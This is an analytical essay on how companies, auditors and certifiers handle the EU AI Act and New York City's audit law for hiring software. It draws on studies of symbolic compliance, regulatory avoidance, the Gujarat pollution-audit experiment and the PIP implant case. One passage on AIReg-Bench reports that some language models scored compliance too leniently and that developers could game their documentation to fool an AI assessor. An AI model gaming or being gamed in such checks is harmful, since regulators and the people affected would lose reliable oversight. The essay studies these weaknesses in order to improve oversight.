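Companies are preparing for the AI Act without most of its standards, and some buyers of AI already mention it in their contracts. Tiplu, a German medical software company, has seen tenders that ask suppliers to promise that a product complies, and will keep complying, with any law that may apply to it. A supplier can sign such a promise without changing its product, and the promise gives the buyer nothing to check. Hacker, Kilian and Costas heard about these clauses while interviewing companies and campaign groups for *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), a study based on 15 interviews and a workshop in autumn 2025. The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and shared its contacts, so companies that find the Act burdensome may be over-represented.

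### What companies buy

Suppose our applicant-ranking company pays for help. It first needs to know whether its software is high-risk, and classification tools offer an answer. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, a research prototype that takes a few facts, such as the system's type and intended use, and returns a risk level under the Act. A consultant can then carry out a gap analysis, comparing the company's records with the Act's requirements and listing what is missing. Policy templates and training courses fill the gaps, and a governance platform stores the documents and tracks who has to update them.

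Some vendors sell AI that does part of the compliance work. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) list several in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. Trustible advertises help with AI regulation, Norm Ai offers to turn legal requirements into changes to a company's procedures, and Vulcan Technologies has a tool for corresponding with regulators. O'Keefe and Frazier add that such claims deserve scepticism because they come from companies seeking customers.

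Of all these products, the classification tool probably matters most, because a company that learns its software is not high-risk has little reason to buy the rest. The tool also deals with a part of the law that is hard to apply. An industrial engineering company told Hacker and colleagues that it was still waiting for the EU's promised examples of where high risk begins. The designers of a tool that gives a definite answer have to decide this themselves, and customers may never see how they did so, as with the privacy software that Waldman studied.

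Many companies will adapt their existing procedures. The online bank N26 estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German rules on risk management in banks. Reusing the records kept under those rules would avoid a lot of duplicated work. But a bank's risk procedures mainly protect the bank, so somebody still has to assess how a credit-scoring system could harm the people it scores. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for much the same reason, because the standard focuses on risks to the organisation rather than to the people affected.

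Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, worried more about keeping documentation up to date. Its interviewee would rather register a system than write "20 or 50" documents and revise them whenever the system changed. Empion, a recruitment technology company, said it had started early by analysing risks, validating its systems and building testing into their design. This is Empion's own account, but it describes work on the product as well as on its documentation.

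### Training staff in AI

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 was the first that most companies had to act on, because it took effect in February 2025 and covers providers and deployers whether or not their systems are high-risk. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, cites Commission guidance suggesting that companies might need to train staff as well as give them the instructions for use. He reports that many companies responded by producing video tutorials.

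A video tutorial is a symbolic structure in Edelman's sense, whether or not it teaches anything. A company can easily count how many employees have watched it, but finding out whether they now recognise a bad recommendation from the software takes more effort, such as testing them on flawed outputs before and after the course. American employers bought diversity training for decades without much evidence that it changed behaviour, so the popularity of AI courses is weak evidence that they work.

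Since the 2026 amendment, a sensible training course has arguably been enough to comply, regardless of what staff learn from it. The law has therefore moved closer to what companies were already doing, as legal endogeneity research would predict. But the amendment was part of a package to simplify EU digital law, and legislators may have wanted to spare small companies a vague duty regardless of what training those companies had bought. The fact that the industry's courses came first does not show that they influenced the new wording.

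Regulators have also shown little sign of deference so far. Several member states had still not appointed their supervisory authorities in mid-2026, so few companies can have had an official examine their training.

### Staff who can measure but not decide

Companies also rely on their own AI ethics and governance staff. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who did this work at eight American technology companies, mostly as engineers, product managers or researchers. The interviews took place between February and July 2023, before the AI Act became law.

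These employees had a good deal of control over finding and measuring problems but much less over fixing them. Fixing a bias, unlike measuring one, may delay a launch or remove a feature. One interviewee, whose team had added a fairness measure to the company's system for testing product changes, said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Another joined a major product launch three months before release and heard that it did not matter what the ethics team found, even though that company had well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

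The law was the strongest argument these employees had. One said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. This counts in the AI Act's favour, because a duty to reduce risk gives an ethics team an argument that does not depend on a manager's goodwill. Some companies also took their formal release reviews seriously. Senior leaders read the documents closely and sometimes suspected that a product team had picked only its best results.

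But relying on the law also narrowed the work. One interviewee said their team used to work on explaining AI decisions to users but had moved to compliance, and now served the business more than the users. A product manager who worked on fairness said a fix stood virtually no chance if it hurt the product and the company faced no legal risk. Ahlawat and her co-authors call the result "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the most basic product worth releasing.

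Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that AI policy is subject to legal endogeneity, and that vague regulation will very probably lead authorities to defer to the industry's standards. Their interviews show companies building structures that often failed to change products, which supports only the first part of that process. The researchers interviewed no regulators or judges, and they left out the companies' legal and policy teams. The prediction about deference comes from Edelman's and Waldman's work.

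They also suggest testing whether an internal check works by recording how often managers approve product updates that exceed a bias limit. Suppose our applicant-ranking company sets a limit on the gap between older and younger applicants, and ten updates in a year exceed it. If managers release all ten unchanged, the limit has no effect, however good the documentation. The company would already have the data, and an authority could ask for it.

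In many companies, the people who interpreted the GDPR may also interpret the AI Act. Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026), in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, analysed 1,143 American advertisements for privacy jobs from the summer of 2025. More than half mentioned AI, and employers often added AI governance to an existing privacy role. More advertisements sought privacy counsel (59) and privacy analysts (48) than privacy engineers (28).

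Privacy staff bring useful experience of running impact assessments, but they may also bring the habits that Waldman criticised. The advertisements cannot show which is more common. Yener and colleagues searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence", so a passing mention counted as much as a major responsibility. European employers may also hire differently.

### Staying outside the Act's categories

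A company can also try to arrange its business so that the AI Act's duties do not apply. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, call this "avoision", an existing legal term for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They count a manoeuvre as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, runs against its purpose and makes economic sense. The incentive can be large, because bringing some systems into compliance could cost up to €400,000, according to estimates they cite. They sort the manoeuvres by what a company tries to escape.

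| What the company tries to do | Example | Why it could defeat the Act's purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the Act's scope | Staff outside the EU read the AI's output and send only their own decision to the EU | The AI still influences what happens to people in the EU |
| Use an exemption | The company presents commercial development as scientific research | Unregulated data or models may later find their way into products |
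| Move to a lighter category | The company markets a tool for schools as a general-purpose model | Schools may use it in the same way, with fewer safeguards |

Companies can also shift duties to one another. Under the Act, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose can become its provider, with the provider's duties. Our applicant-ranking company might therefore describe its product as a tool for organising applications, knowing that employers will use it to reject people. A deployer that wants to adapt a high-risk system without becoming its provider might change the system's written instructions instead of retraining it, even if the effect is the same.

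Some of these manoeuvres would probably fail. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might add a human reviewer, then argue that its software now only gives advice and is no longer autonomous enough to count as an AI system. But the Act's definition expressly includes systems that produce recommendations. According to its preamble, the Act should also cover systems outside the EU if their output is meant for use inside it.

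The taxonomy is mostly a set of hypotheses. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they had few documented cases of avoision under the AI Act to draw on, and they often argue from other fields. When the EU regulated genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules.

Hacker and colleagues found that some companies limited or avoided high-risk AI uses and others had postponed compliance until supervisors were in place. Neither is necessarily avoision. A company that abandons a risky use because it cannot make that use safe is arguably doing what the legislators wanted, and one that waited in 2025 was not breaking the high-risk duties, because they did not yet apply.

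Avoision removes a system from the law's reach, whereas legal endogeneity weakens a duty that still applies. Intermediaries could connect the two if, for example, consultants all advised that some kind of human review made a hiring tool exempt, and authorities accepted this without looking at how the reviewers worked. The industry's reading would then have narrowed the law.

### Can software judge compliance?

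Interest in using language models to assess compliance has grown because assessments are expensive. Marino and colleagues cite estimates from 2021 that assessing one system could take two and a half days and cost €7,500. They wanted to test how well the models assess compliance, but companies publish almost none of the technical documentation that the Act requires. They therefore had a cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts of documentation for fictional high-risk systems, with uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Each excerpt concerned one article of the Act, and they steered about two-thirds of the excerpts towards a breach.

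Three members of a team of six law students, graduates and qualified lawyers scored each excerpt for the system's probability of compliance, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten language models then did the same. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the human median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest, o3 mini, was much too lenient, scoring 54.2% of the excerpts above the median and only 1.7% below it. When the researchers told GPT-4o, another lenient model, to be harsh, its bias shrank but its scores matched the human scores less well on every other measure.

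Most of these models date from 2025, and companies now have much stronger ones, so a model's inability to read the documents is unlikely to be the main obstacle for long. Disagreement among the experts is a harder problem. They scored one excerpt on risk management in credit scoring 1, 5 and 5. A model that matches the median may only be reproducing a compromise between people who read the Act differently, and neither courts nor harmonised standards had settled who was right.

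The test also covered only documents, because the systems they described did not exist. Even so, the excerpts, which a cheap model had written, convinced many of the experts. Their median score for plausibility was 4 out of 5, and 111 of their 360 compliance scores were the maximum. Marino and colleagues warn that real developers could also manipulate their documentation to get a good score from an AI assessor.

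### What a document proves when it costs almost nothing

Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, expects AI to bring the cost of compliance close to zero. He argues that AI could at least partly automate every requirement in the AI Act, including the technical documentation, the risk summaries and the literacy videos. He also cites reports that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. But his definition of compliance cost covers only the paperwork and the judgment that goes into it. It excludes the cost of changing a product or a company's behaviour, which is where most substantive compliance happens.

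O'Keefe and Frazier, who generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, agree that automation could make regulation easier to accept. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a law would take effect only once software could do most of the compliance work cheaply. In their example, a rule about models that could help someone engineer a pathogen would not apply until a tool could identify such models with error rates of no more than 1%, at no more than $10,000 per model. This would protect small companies from high costs, but O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the danger could arrive before the tool.

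They also suggest that a company using an approved tool properly might face fewer inspections, or that an authority might presume it compliant unless evidence showed otherwise. Regulators would have to be confident that the tool produced the intended safety results, and a company that gave the tool misleading information would lose the protection. Their conditions are sensible, but the second is hard to enforce because an authority may have to examine the AI system itself to discover that the company described it wrongly.

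Inspectors learn less from compliance documents when they are easy to produce, even if every company is honest about its product. When a risk assessment takes weeks, a complete one is modest evidence that somebody has thought about the risks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all providers have tested their systems properly, and all of them have a complete file. If files take so much work that only 40% of the other providers have one, an inspector who sees a complete file can be about 71% confident that the provider did the testing. Once software gives every provider a complete file, that figure falls to 50%, the same as if the inspector had not read the file.

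Automation could also produce better evidence. Many of the tasks that O'Keefe and Frazier want to automate are tests of an AI system, such as searching for flaws or measuring performance. If a company kept the raw results and let an authority repeat the tests, cheaper testing would make the company's claims easier to check. Regulators could also use AI to check every file for contradictions. The benefit depends on whether companies use the savings to test their products more or only to write longer descriptions of them.

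Some duties cannot be automated. Ohm gives the example of rules that require people to work together, such as review by an oversight committee. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, raises a similar difficulty, because even if software can write the oversight policy, a person still has to notice the AI system's mistakes.

### Two reviewers with the same paperwork

In this invented example, two employers use the same company's applicant-ranking software. At each employer, the software recommends advancing or rejecting 400 applicants a day, and one reviewer checks all 400 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong. Both employers have a written oversight policy, a named overseer and a certificate showing that the overseer has completed training. The reviewer at the first employer catches 2 of the 20 errors, and the reviewer at the second catches 16. For simplicity, neither reviewer ever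 overturns a correct recommendation.

| | First employer | Second employer |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, named overseer and training certificate | Yes | Yes |
| Errors caught each day | 2 | 16 |
| Errors that stand each day | 18 | 4 |
| Correct decisions without a reviewer | 95% | 95% |
| Correct decisions after review | 95.5% | 99% |
| Errors that stand in a year of 220 working days | 3,960 | 880 |

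Checking 400 applications in an eight-hour day leaves 72 seconds for each, without breaks, and people tend to rely too much on advice from AI, so the first reviewer may not be lazy. The provider can help by showing reviewers the application before the software's recommendation, and the employer decides how many applications each person checks. Either could be responsible for the difference, but none of the three documents would show it.

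Article 14 calls for effective oversight but sets no minimum share of errors reviewers must catch. An inspector might check how often each reviewer overrules the software, which the system's logs could show. The rates here are 0.5% and 4%, but a reviewer who overturned 16 correct recommendations and missed every error would also have a rate of 4%.

A better test is to mix in some applications for which the right answer is already known. If the employers planted 50 errors over a month, the first reviewer would catch about 5 and the second about 40. The planted errors would have to be clear, such as a rejected applicant whose degree the software had failed to read, because good recruiters can reasonably disagree about which of two qualified people to interview.

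## Can auditors and certifiers tell real safety from good paperwork?

Planting known errors in a reviewer's queue tests behaviour by showing how many the reviewer catches. Auditors and certifiers often run easier checks, which may cover an organisation's procedures, the documents about a particular system, or how that system behaves under test. A company can pass one of these checks while failing another.

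Suppose an auditor visits our applicant-ranking company. To check its procedures, she asks whether staff must test every new version for age bias, and whether they do. To check its documents, she reads the current version's technical file to see whether it reports the test and covers everything the AI Act requires. To check the software's behaviour, she feeds it 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in clues to the applicant's age, and counts how often it ranks the older applicant lower.

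If the company's own test compares only 30-year-olds with 40-year-olds, the company could follow its procedure faithfully and write an accurate file without noticing that the software marks down people over 55. The paired applications would expose this. But a test of behaviour covers only the version and situations the auditor tried. If the company updates the software a month later, its procedures determine whether anyone tests the new version.

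### What each certificate or assessment covers

| Route | Procedures | Documents about the system | Behaviour under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside certifier audits them | The certifier may sample them to see whether staff follow the procedures | The certifier need not test any system |
| AI Act, internal control | The provider checks its own | The provider checks its own | The provider runs its own tests, and nobody has to repeat them before sale |
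| AI Act, notified body | The notified body audits them | The notified body examines them | The notified body can demand more tests, and must run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory |
| AI in regulated products, with an outside check | The notified body audits them | The notified body examines them | The notified body has the same testing powers |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore shows that an organisation manages AI in an orderly way, not that a particular product is accurate or fair. Certification is also voluntary, and the Commission does not accept the standard as a route to compliance with the Act. Companies still have reasons to buy outside assurance of this kind. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026), a working paper by a German law professor, lists several: reassuring investors and customers, satisfying insurers, and producing records that help a company defend itself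 in court. A company can get most of these benefits without anyone testing its software.

The notified-body route is much stronger on paper. Under Annex VII of the Act, the notified body can see the provider's training and testing data. It can also examine the trained model, but only after other reasonable ways of verifying compliance have failed. Langenbucher describes a debate about how much access auditors need. With "black-box" access, an auditor chooses the inputs and observes the outputs, which would be enough for the paired applications. "White-box" access adds the model's internal workings and training data. Some researchers consider it essential for the most advanced models because black-box tests can miss important safety properties.

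Our applicant-ranking company can avoid all of this, because providers of hiring software assess themselves. Langenbucher reports that legal commentators agree such a provider may still choose to hire a notified body. A careful company might do so to stand out from its competitors, but one that suspected its software was biased would have little reason to.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

An outside auditor usually depends on the company it audits for its fee and for next year's contract. Economists have traditionally expected reputation to keep such auditors honest, because a firm with hundreds of clients stands to lose more from a scandal than it could gain by going easy on any one of them.

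Langenbucher explains why concern for reputation can fail to keep auditors honest. Customers may never discover that an audit was poor, one client may be worth more to the firm than its reputation, and a firm that also sells consulting has more business to protect. In AI, new specialist firms have little reputation to lose and might attract clients by being lenient. The large accounting firms have more reputation to lose, but they also have consulting business to protect.

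Finance offers some evidence that commercial pressure distorts judgment. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of a credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the team responsible for winning business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Duflo and her colleagues tested the effect of commercial pressure directly by changing how auditors got work and were paid.

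### An experiment with polluting factories

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor would visit three times, measure the plant's air and water pollution, and report to the state regulator. The court also required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

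The safeguards did not work. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Many audits cost less than taking the measurements would have, so auditors had probably invented some of the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly selected about half of the plants for a new system, which had four parts:

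- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year, enough to cover proper measurements. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure the pollution again, covering a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
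- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to these "back-checks".

Even a fairly low rate of back-checks can catch an auditor who cheats repeatedly. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who invented the results of ten visits would have an 89% chance of being back-checked at least once.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Back-checks put the figure at 59%. Auditors placed 73% of their readings just below the limit, a range that contained only 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, about 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

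The new system reduced such false passes by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors joining the experiment. Some misreporting remained, since auditors in the new system still recorded too many readings just under the particulate limit.

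Plants' emissions also fell by 28% once their auditors reported more honestly, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which all four researchers belong. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits had lost their water or electricity supply at least once as a penalty. Honest audits might have achieved much less if the regulator had ignored them.

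The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Gujarat made random assignment of auditors compulsory across the state in 2015.

The lesson applies only partly to AI. Pollution has agreed units and legal limits, so a second measurement can show that the first was wrong. But two honest auditors could disagree about whether a hiring tool treats older people fairly because they defined "equally qualified" differently. A regulator would have to settle on a test before it could catch anyone misreporting the result. AI is easier to back-check in one way, because a company can preserve the exact version of the software that the auditor tested, while a factory's smoke changes from day to day.

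### The breast implants that passed

Certifiers can also miss a danger because their task does not include looking for it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants from cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade material it was supposed to use. EU law required a notified body to take part in certifying such implants, and PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, to audit its quality system (Brick Court Chambers, *Comfort for notified body in breast implant case*, 2017). In 2010, the French authorities established that PIP had used the wrong silicone.

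Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV. She argued that TÜV should have made unannounced inspections, and that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that the directive on medical devices gave notified bodies, which certify devices, no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. However, they had to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The Court left to national law the question of when a certifier that breached its duties would have to compensate patients.

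German and French courts then applied national law differently to the same certifier. Germany's Federal Court of Justice found that TÜV had met its obligations and was entitled to rely on the documents PIP gave it. French courts, in litigation that had begun before the EU ruling, found TÜV negligent for issuing certificates without enough care. Langenbucher notes that the French finding made it possible for thousands of patients to claim compensation.

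In the PIP case, the EU Court ruled on how much checking the law required of the certifier. It did not treat the certificate as proof that the implants were safe, so the case is not quite an example of deference in Edelman's sense. But patients could easily have assumed that somebody had examined the implants, when the certifier had mainly examined a quality system and documents. Langenbucher calls this an expectation gap and predicts that it will be wider for AI because customers know so little about what an AI auditor can see.

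Legislators later closed part of the gap by requiring notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers of medical devices. This is evidence that a weak check can be strengthened even after it has been accepted. However, the reform followed a scandal in which investigators could analyse the silicone and patients could identify the product that had harmed them. Harm from biased hiring software is harder to trace, because an applicant ranked too low will usually learn only that somebody else got the interview.

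The AI Act requires notified bodies to periodically audit a provider's quality management system and lets them retest the AI during those audits, but Annex VII does not mention unannounced visits. A dishonest provider could do what the breast implant maker PIP did and submit one version for assessment while selling another. The simplest protection would be for the notified body to test the version customers receive, without telling the provider when.

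### When do companies keep their promises?

Most providers of high-risk AI will check their own compliance, so it matters whether companies that promise to police themselves do so. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had formally committed to find and report their own violations. Sites were more likely to keep this commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made it without an explicit threat of penalties. Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

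Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could use a company's sincere wish to comply but could not replace ordinary enforcement. The AI Act combines the two, since national authorities can inspect a system after its provider has assessed it. Whether self-assessment works will therefore depend heavily on how closely those authorities inspect systems.

Toffel and Short's companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that sites that committed to self-policing had fewer accidental releases of toxic pollution on average, and that regulators then inspected them less. The evidence for both effects was strong only at sites with clean records. Regulators seem to have reduced inspections roughly where they had reason to, which is more discerning than the deference Edelman found among judges.

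European authorities will find it harder to be so selective at first, because no AI provider will have a compliance record when the high-risk duties take effect. An authority could use a company's record under the GDPR or discrimination law as a rough guide, but it would do better to inspect a random sample of self-assessed systems in the first few years. These inspections would create the missing records and remind other providers that they could be inspected too.

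### How independent are notified bodies?

Article 31 of the AI Act requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its staff may not help design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, and it may not sell consultancy that could compromise its judgment. It also needs competent staff, sound internal procedures and liability insurance. National authorities monitor these bodies after approving them, and the Commission lists them in a public database, NANDO.

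Article 31's ban on consultancy addresses one of the main conflicts of interest in ordinary auditing, but it covers only notified bodies. A consultancy that helps our applicant-ranking company with its self-assessment could design the company's bias test, advise on how to pass it and then issue a reassuring report without breaching Article 31.

Even a notified body relies on the provider for its fee and for repeat business. In this respect, Article 31 resembles Gujarat's original safeguards more than the reforms that worked there. It sets conditions for becoming an assessor, and bad assessors can lose their status, but the provider still chooses the assessor and nobody routinely repeats a sample of its tests. European authorities may supervise notified bodies much better than Gujarat's regulator supervised its auditors, so the result need not be as bad. But the Gujarat experiment suggests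 that qualifications and formal independence are not enough.

Providers have no such choice when a public authority takes the notified body's place, as it does for biometric systems meant for police or immigration authorities. The authority doesn't need to please a paying customer, although it may still be reluctant to obstruct another public body.

### Should auditors pay when they get it wrong?

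Auditors would be more careful if they were liable for the harm that certified products cause. Some scholars of financial markets have proposed strict liability, which would make an auditor pay, perhaps up to a cap, even if it had not been negligent. Langenbucher argues against applying this to AI for three main reasons.

AI auditing standards are too unsettled for strict liability to suit auditors. A financial auditor works with terms such as "going concern", whose meaning is well established, while researchers still disagree about what makes an AI system fair. Neither auditors nor their insurers could predict which judgments a court would later call wrong, so insurance would be expensive. Auditors would also protect themselves by recommending far more checks than a system needed. Strict liability works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, and an auditor that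 has examined only one question, such as bias, with limited access to the system is badly placed to prevent other kinds of harm.

These are good reasons to reject strict liability for now, but weaker reasons to reject liability for negligence. An auditor who certifies a system without running the promised tests has failed by any definition of fairness. Victims may still struggle to recover compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software but does not treat certifiers as manufacturers, and in October 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Langenbucher thinks the insurance that Article 31 requires probably protects the provider rather than the people its system harms.

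Langenbucher instead proposes that auditors publish their general testing methods and standards, and that each audited company receive a short certificate or score that does not reveal its trade secrets. Competitors, regulators and researchers could then criticise weak methods, and developers could prepare for the tests. She accepts that auditors would lose some of the commercial value of their methods, and that publication might lock in standards too early.

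If auditors published their methods, buyers could spot a poor test, such as one that checked hiring software for age bias on 50 applications when another auditor used 5,000. Gujarat's auditors and back-checkers were supposed to use the same standard procedures, but many of the auditors' results were still false. Exposing a false result requires repeating the measurement. To do that for an AI system, somebody outside the company would need access to the system and the test data, which Langenbucher's short certificates would not provide.

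### Would compulsory audits help?

The law rarely requires a company to commission an independent AI audit, though New York City's rules on hiring software do. In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, a position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) call for outside audits of all high-risk systems before sale. They want the European Commission to use its existing power under Article 43(6) to extend the notified-body procedure to areas where companies now assess their own systems. They also recommend repeat audits as systems change, a register of audit results, and funding for audits that involve the people an AI system affects.

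Their best argument is that outsiders have found harms that internal checks did not disclose. They cite a welfare-fraud detection system in Rotterdam that singled out people on low incomes. Their other main example, the hiring software company Workday, is weaker than they suggest. An American court allowed an age discrimination claim against Workday to proceed as a collective action, but it did not rule that the company's software discriminated.

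Two of the nine contributors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a certifier that could gain business from compulsory audits. This is a reason to look for independent evidence that such audits would work, though it does not invalidate the proposal. The other seven contributors come from universities and research or civil society organisations.

Extending outside assessment raises serious practical problems. According to Langenbucher, EU lawmakers originally wanted more of it but did not want to make member states build up notified bodies in a rush. Delays in setting up conformity assessment later helped persuade legislators to postpone the high-risk duties. If the Commission extended outside assessment before enough competent bodies existed, providers would have to wait, and overworked assessors would be tempted to read the file and skip the tests. Small companies would also struggle most with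 the fees.

A check before sale is a limited tool for software whose effects depend on its users. Smuha and Yeung criticise the Act for regulating AI much like toys or radio equipment, as a stand-alone product rather than part of a larger social system. An auditor could show that our company's software ranks older and younger applicants alike in a laboratory, but not that an employer's staff will interpret its rankings sensibly.

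The largest difficulty is that Gujarat's audits were already compulsory when auditors were making up their readings. If the Commission used Article 43(6), notified bodies would gain many more customers, but providers would still choose and pay them. Member states could at least have somebody repeat a random sample of the tests and publish how often the results matched. To assign assessors at random, as Gujarat now does, EU legislators would probably have to amend the Act, which currently lets providers choose.

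## What did New York City's audit law for hiring software produce?

New York City has required independent audits of some hiring software since 2023. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, as in Gujarat before the experiment. Researchers have counted and read the audits and interviewed the auditors, so this is one of the few AI laws whose results have been studied.

The law covers software whose scores, classifications or recommendations "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer may use such a tool only if:

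- an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year
- the employer has published a summary of the latest results on its website
- the employer gives candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tells them which characteristics the tool will assess.

A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500, with each day of unlawful use counting as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

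No audit result counts as failing. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Employers must still obey discrimination law, which other agencies enforce. The required tests cover only race, ethnicity and sex, so employers could use our applicant-ranking company's software for years without anyone testing how it treats older people.

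### What the auditor calculates

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines as the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool selects 60 of 200 women and 100 of 250 men, the rates are 30% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 only requires the employer to publish the ratio, even if it is below 0.8.

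The department's own example of an audit includes a much lower impact ratio, 0.33 for Asian women, for a tool that scores applicants on "culture fit". The example includes only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain some of the gap. But an employer with the same result from thousands of applicants could also publish it and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares how often members of each group score above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 200 women and 200 men, and 100 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, meaning the two rates are equal. But if the employer interviews only the 40 highest scorers, and 30 of them are men, it interviews 15% of the men and 5% of the women. The ratio for interviews, the outcome that matters to applicants,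 is 0.33.

### Why most employers published nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 had published a notice.

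Most employers in the sample had hired Cornell graduates or ran well-known internships, so the rates may differ among other employers. The students could not see notices that employers sent only after somebody applied.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because the department's rules make coverage depend on how an employer uses a tool. A tool "substantially assists" a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers use our company's ranking alongside applicants' work experience and a written test. The first gives the ranking 40% of the weight and the others 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives the ranking 30% and the others 35% each, so it does not. Outsiders cannot see the weights, so they cannot tell which employer needs an audit.

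An employer with no published audit might not use hiring software, or might have decided that its software is exempt. It might also be looking for an auditor or hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can identify employers that comply but not those that violate the law.

The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. That employer avoided the audit, but it also avoided using an unaudited tool on New York applicants, which is arguably a success for the law.

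Hiding a bad result can make financial sense. Fines for daily violations come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published impact ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to publish the results. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, if not most, violated the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in published audits were below 0.8. Selective publication would produce this pattern, but the researchers could not prove that it had.

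Most of this looks like avoidance. An employer that lowers a ranking's official weight to escape an audit is exploiting the law's definition, and one that hides a required audit is breaking the law. Neither is symbolic compliance, which has to be visible to reassure anyone.

### How auditors settled the open terms

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Interviewees who knew how the city had drafted the law said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of a covered tool. In public comments on the final draft of the rules, civil society groups wanted the city to drop the "substantially assist" test because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry wanted to keep the test, and the city did. Both were ordinary lobbying over the text rather than legal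 endogeneity.

Auditors and their clients did have to interpret much of what remained. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The interviews show how they handled some of these questions:

- **Independence.** The rules exclude anyone who works for the employer or vendor, has a financial interest in either, or helped to develop the tool. The city does not approve or license auditors. Some interviewees thought an auditor could also advise a client on fixing its tool, while others thought advice would compromise the audit. Some employers had even used another of their own departments, which the rules plainly forbid.
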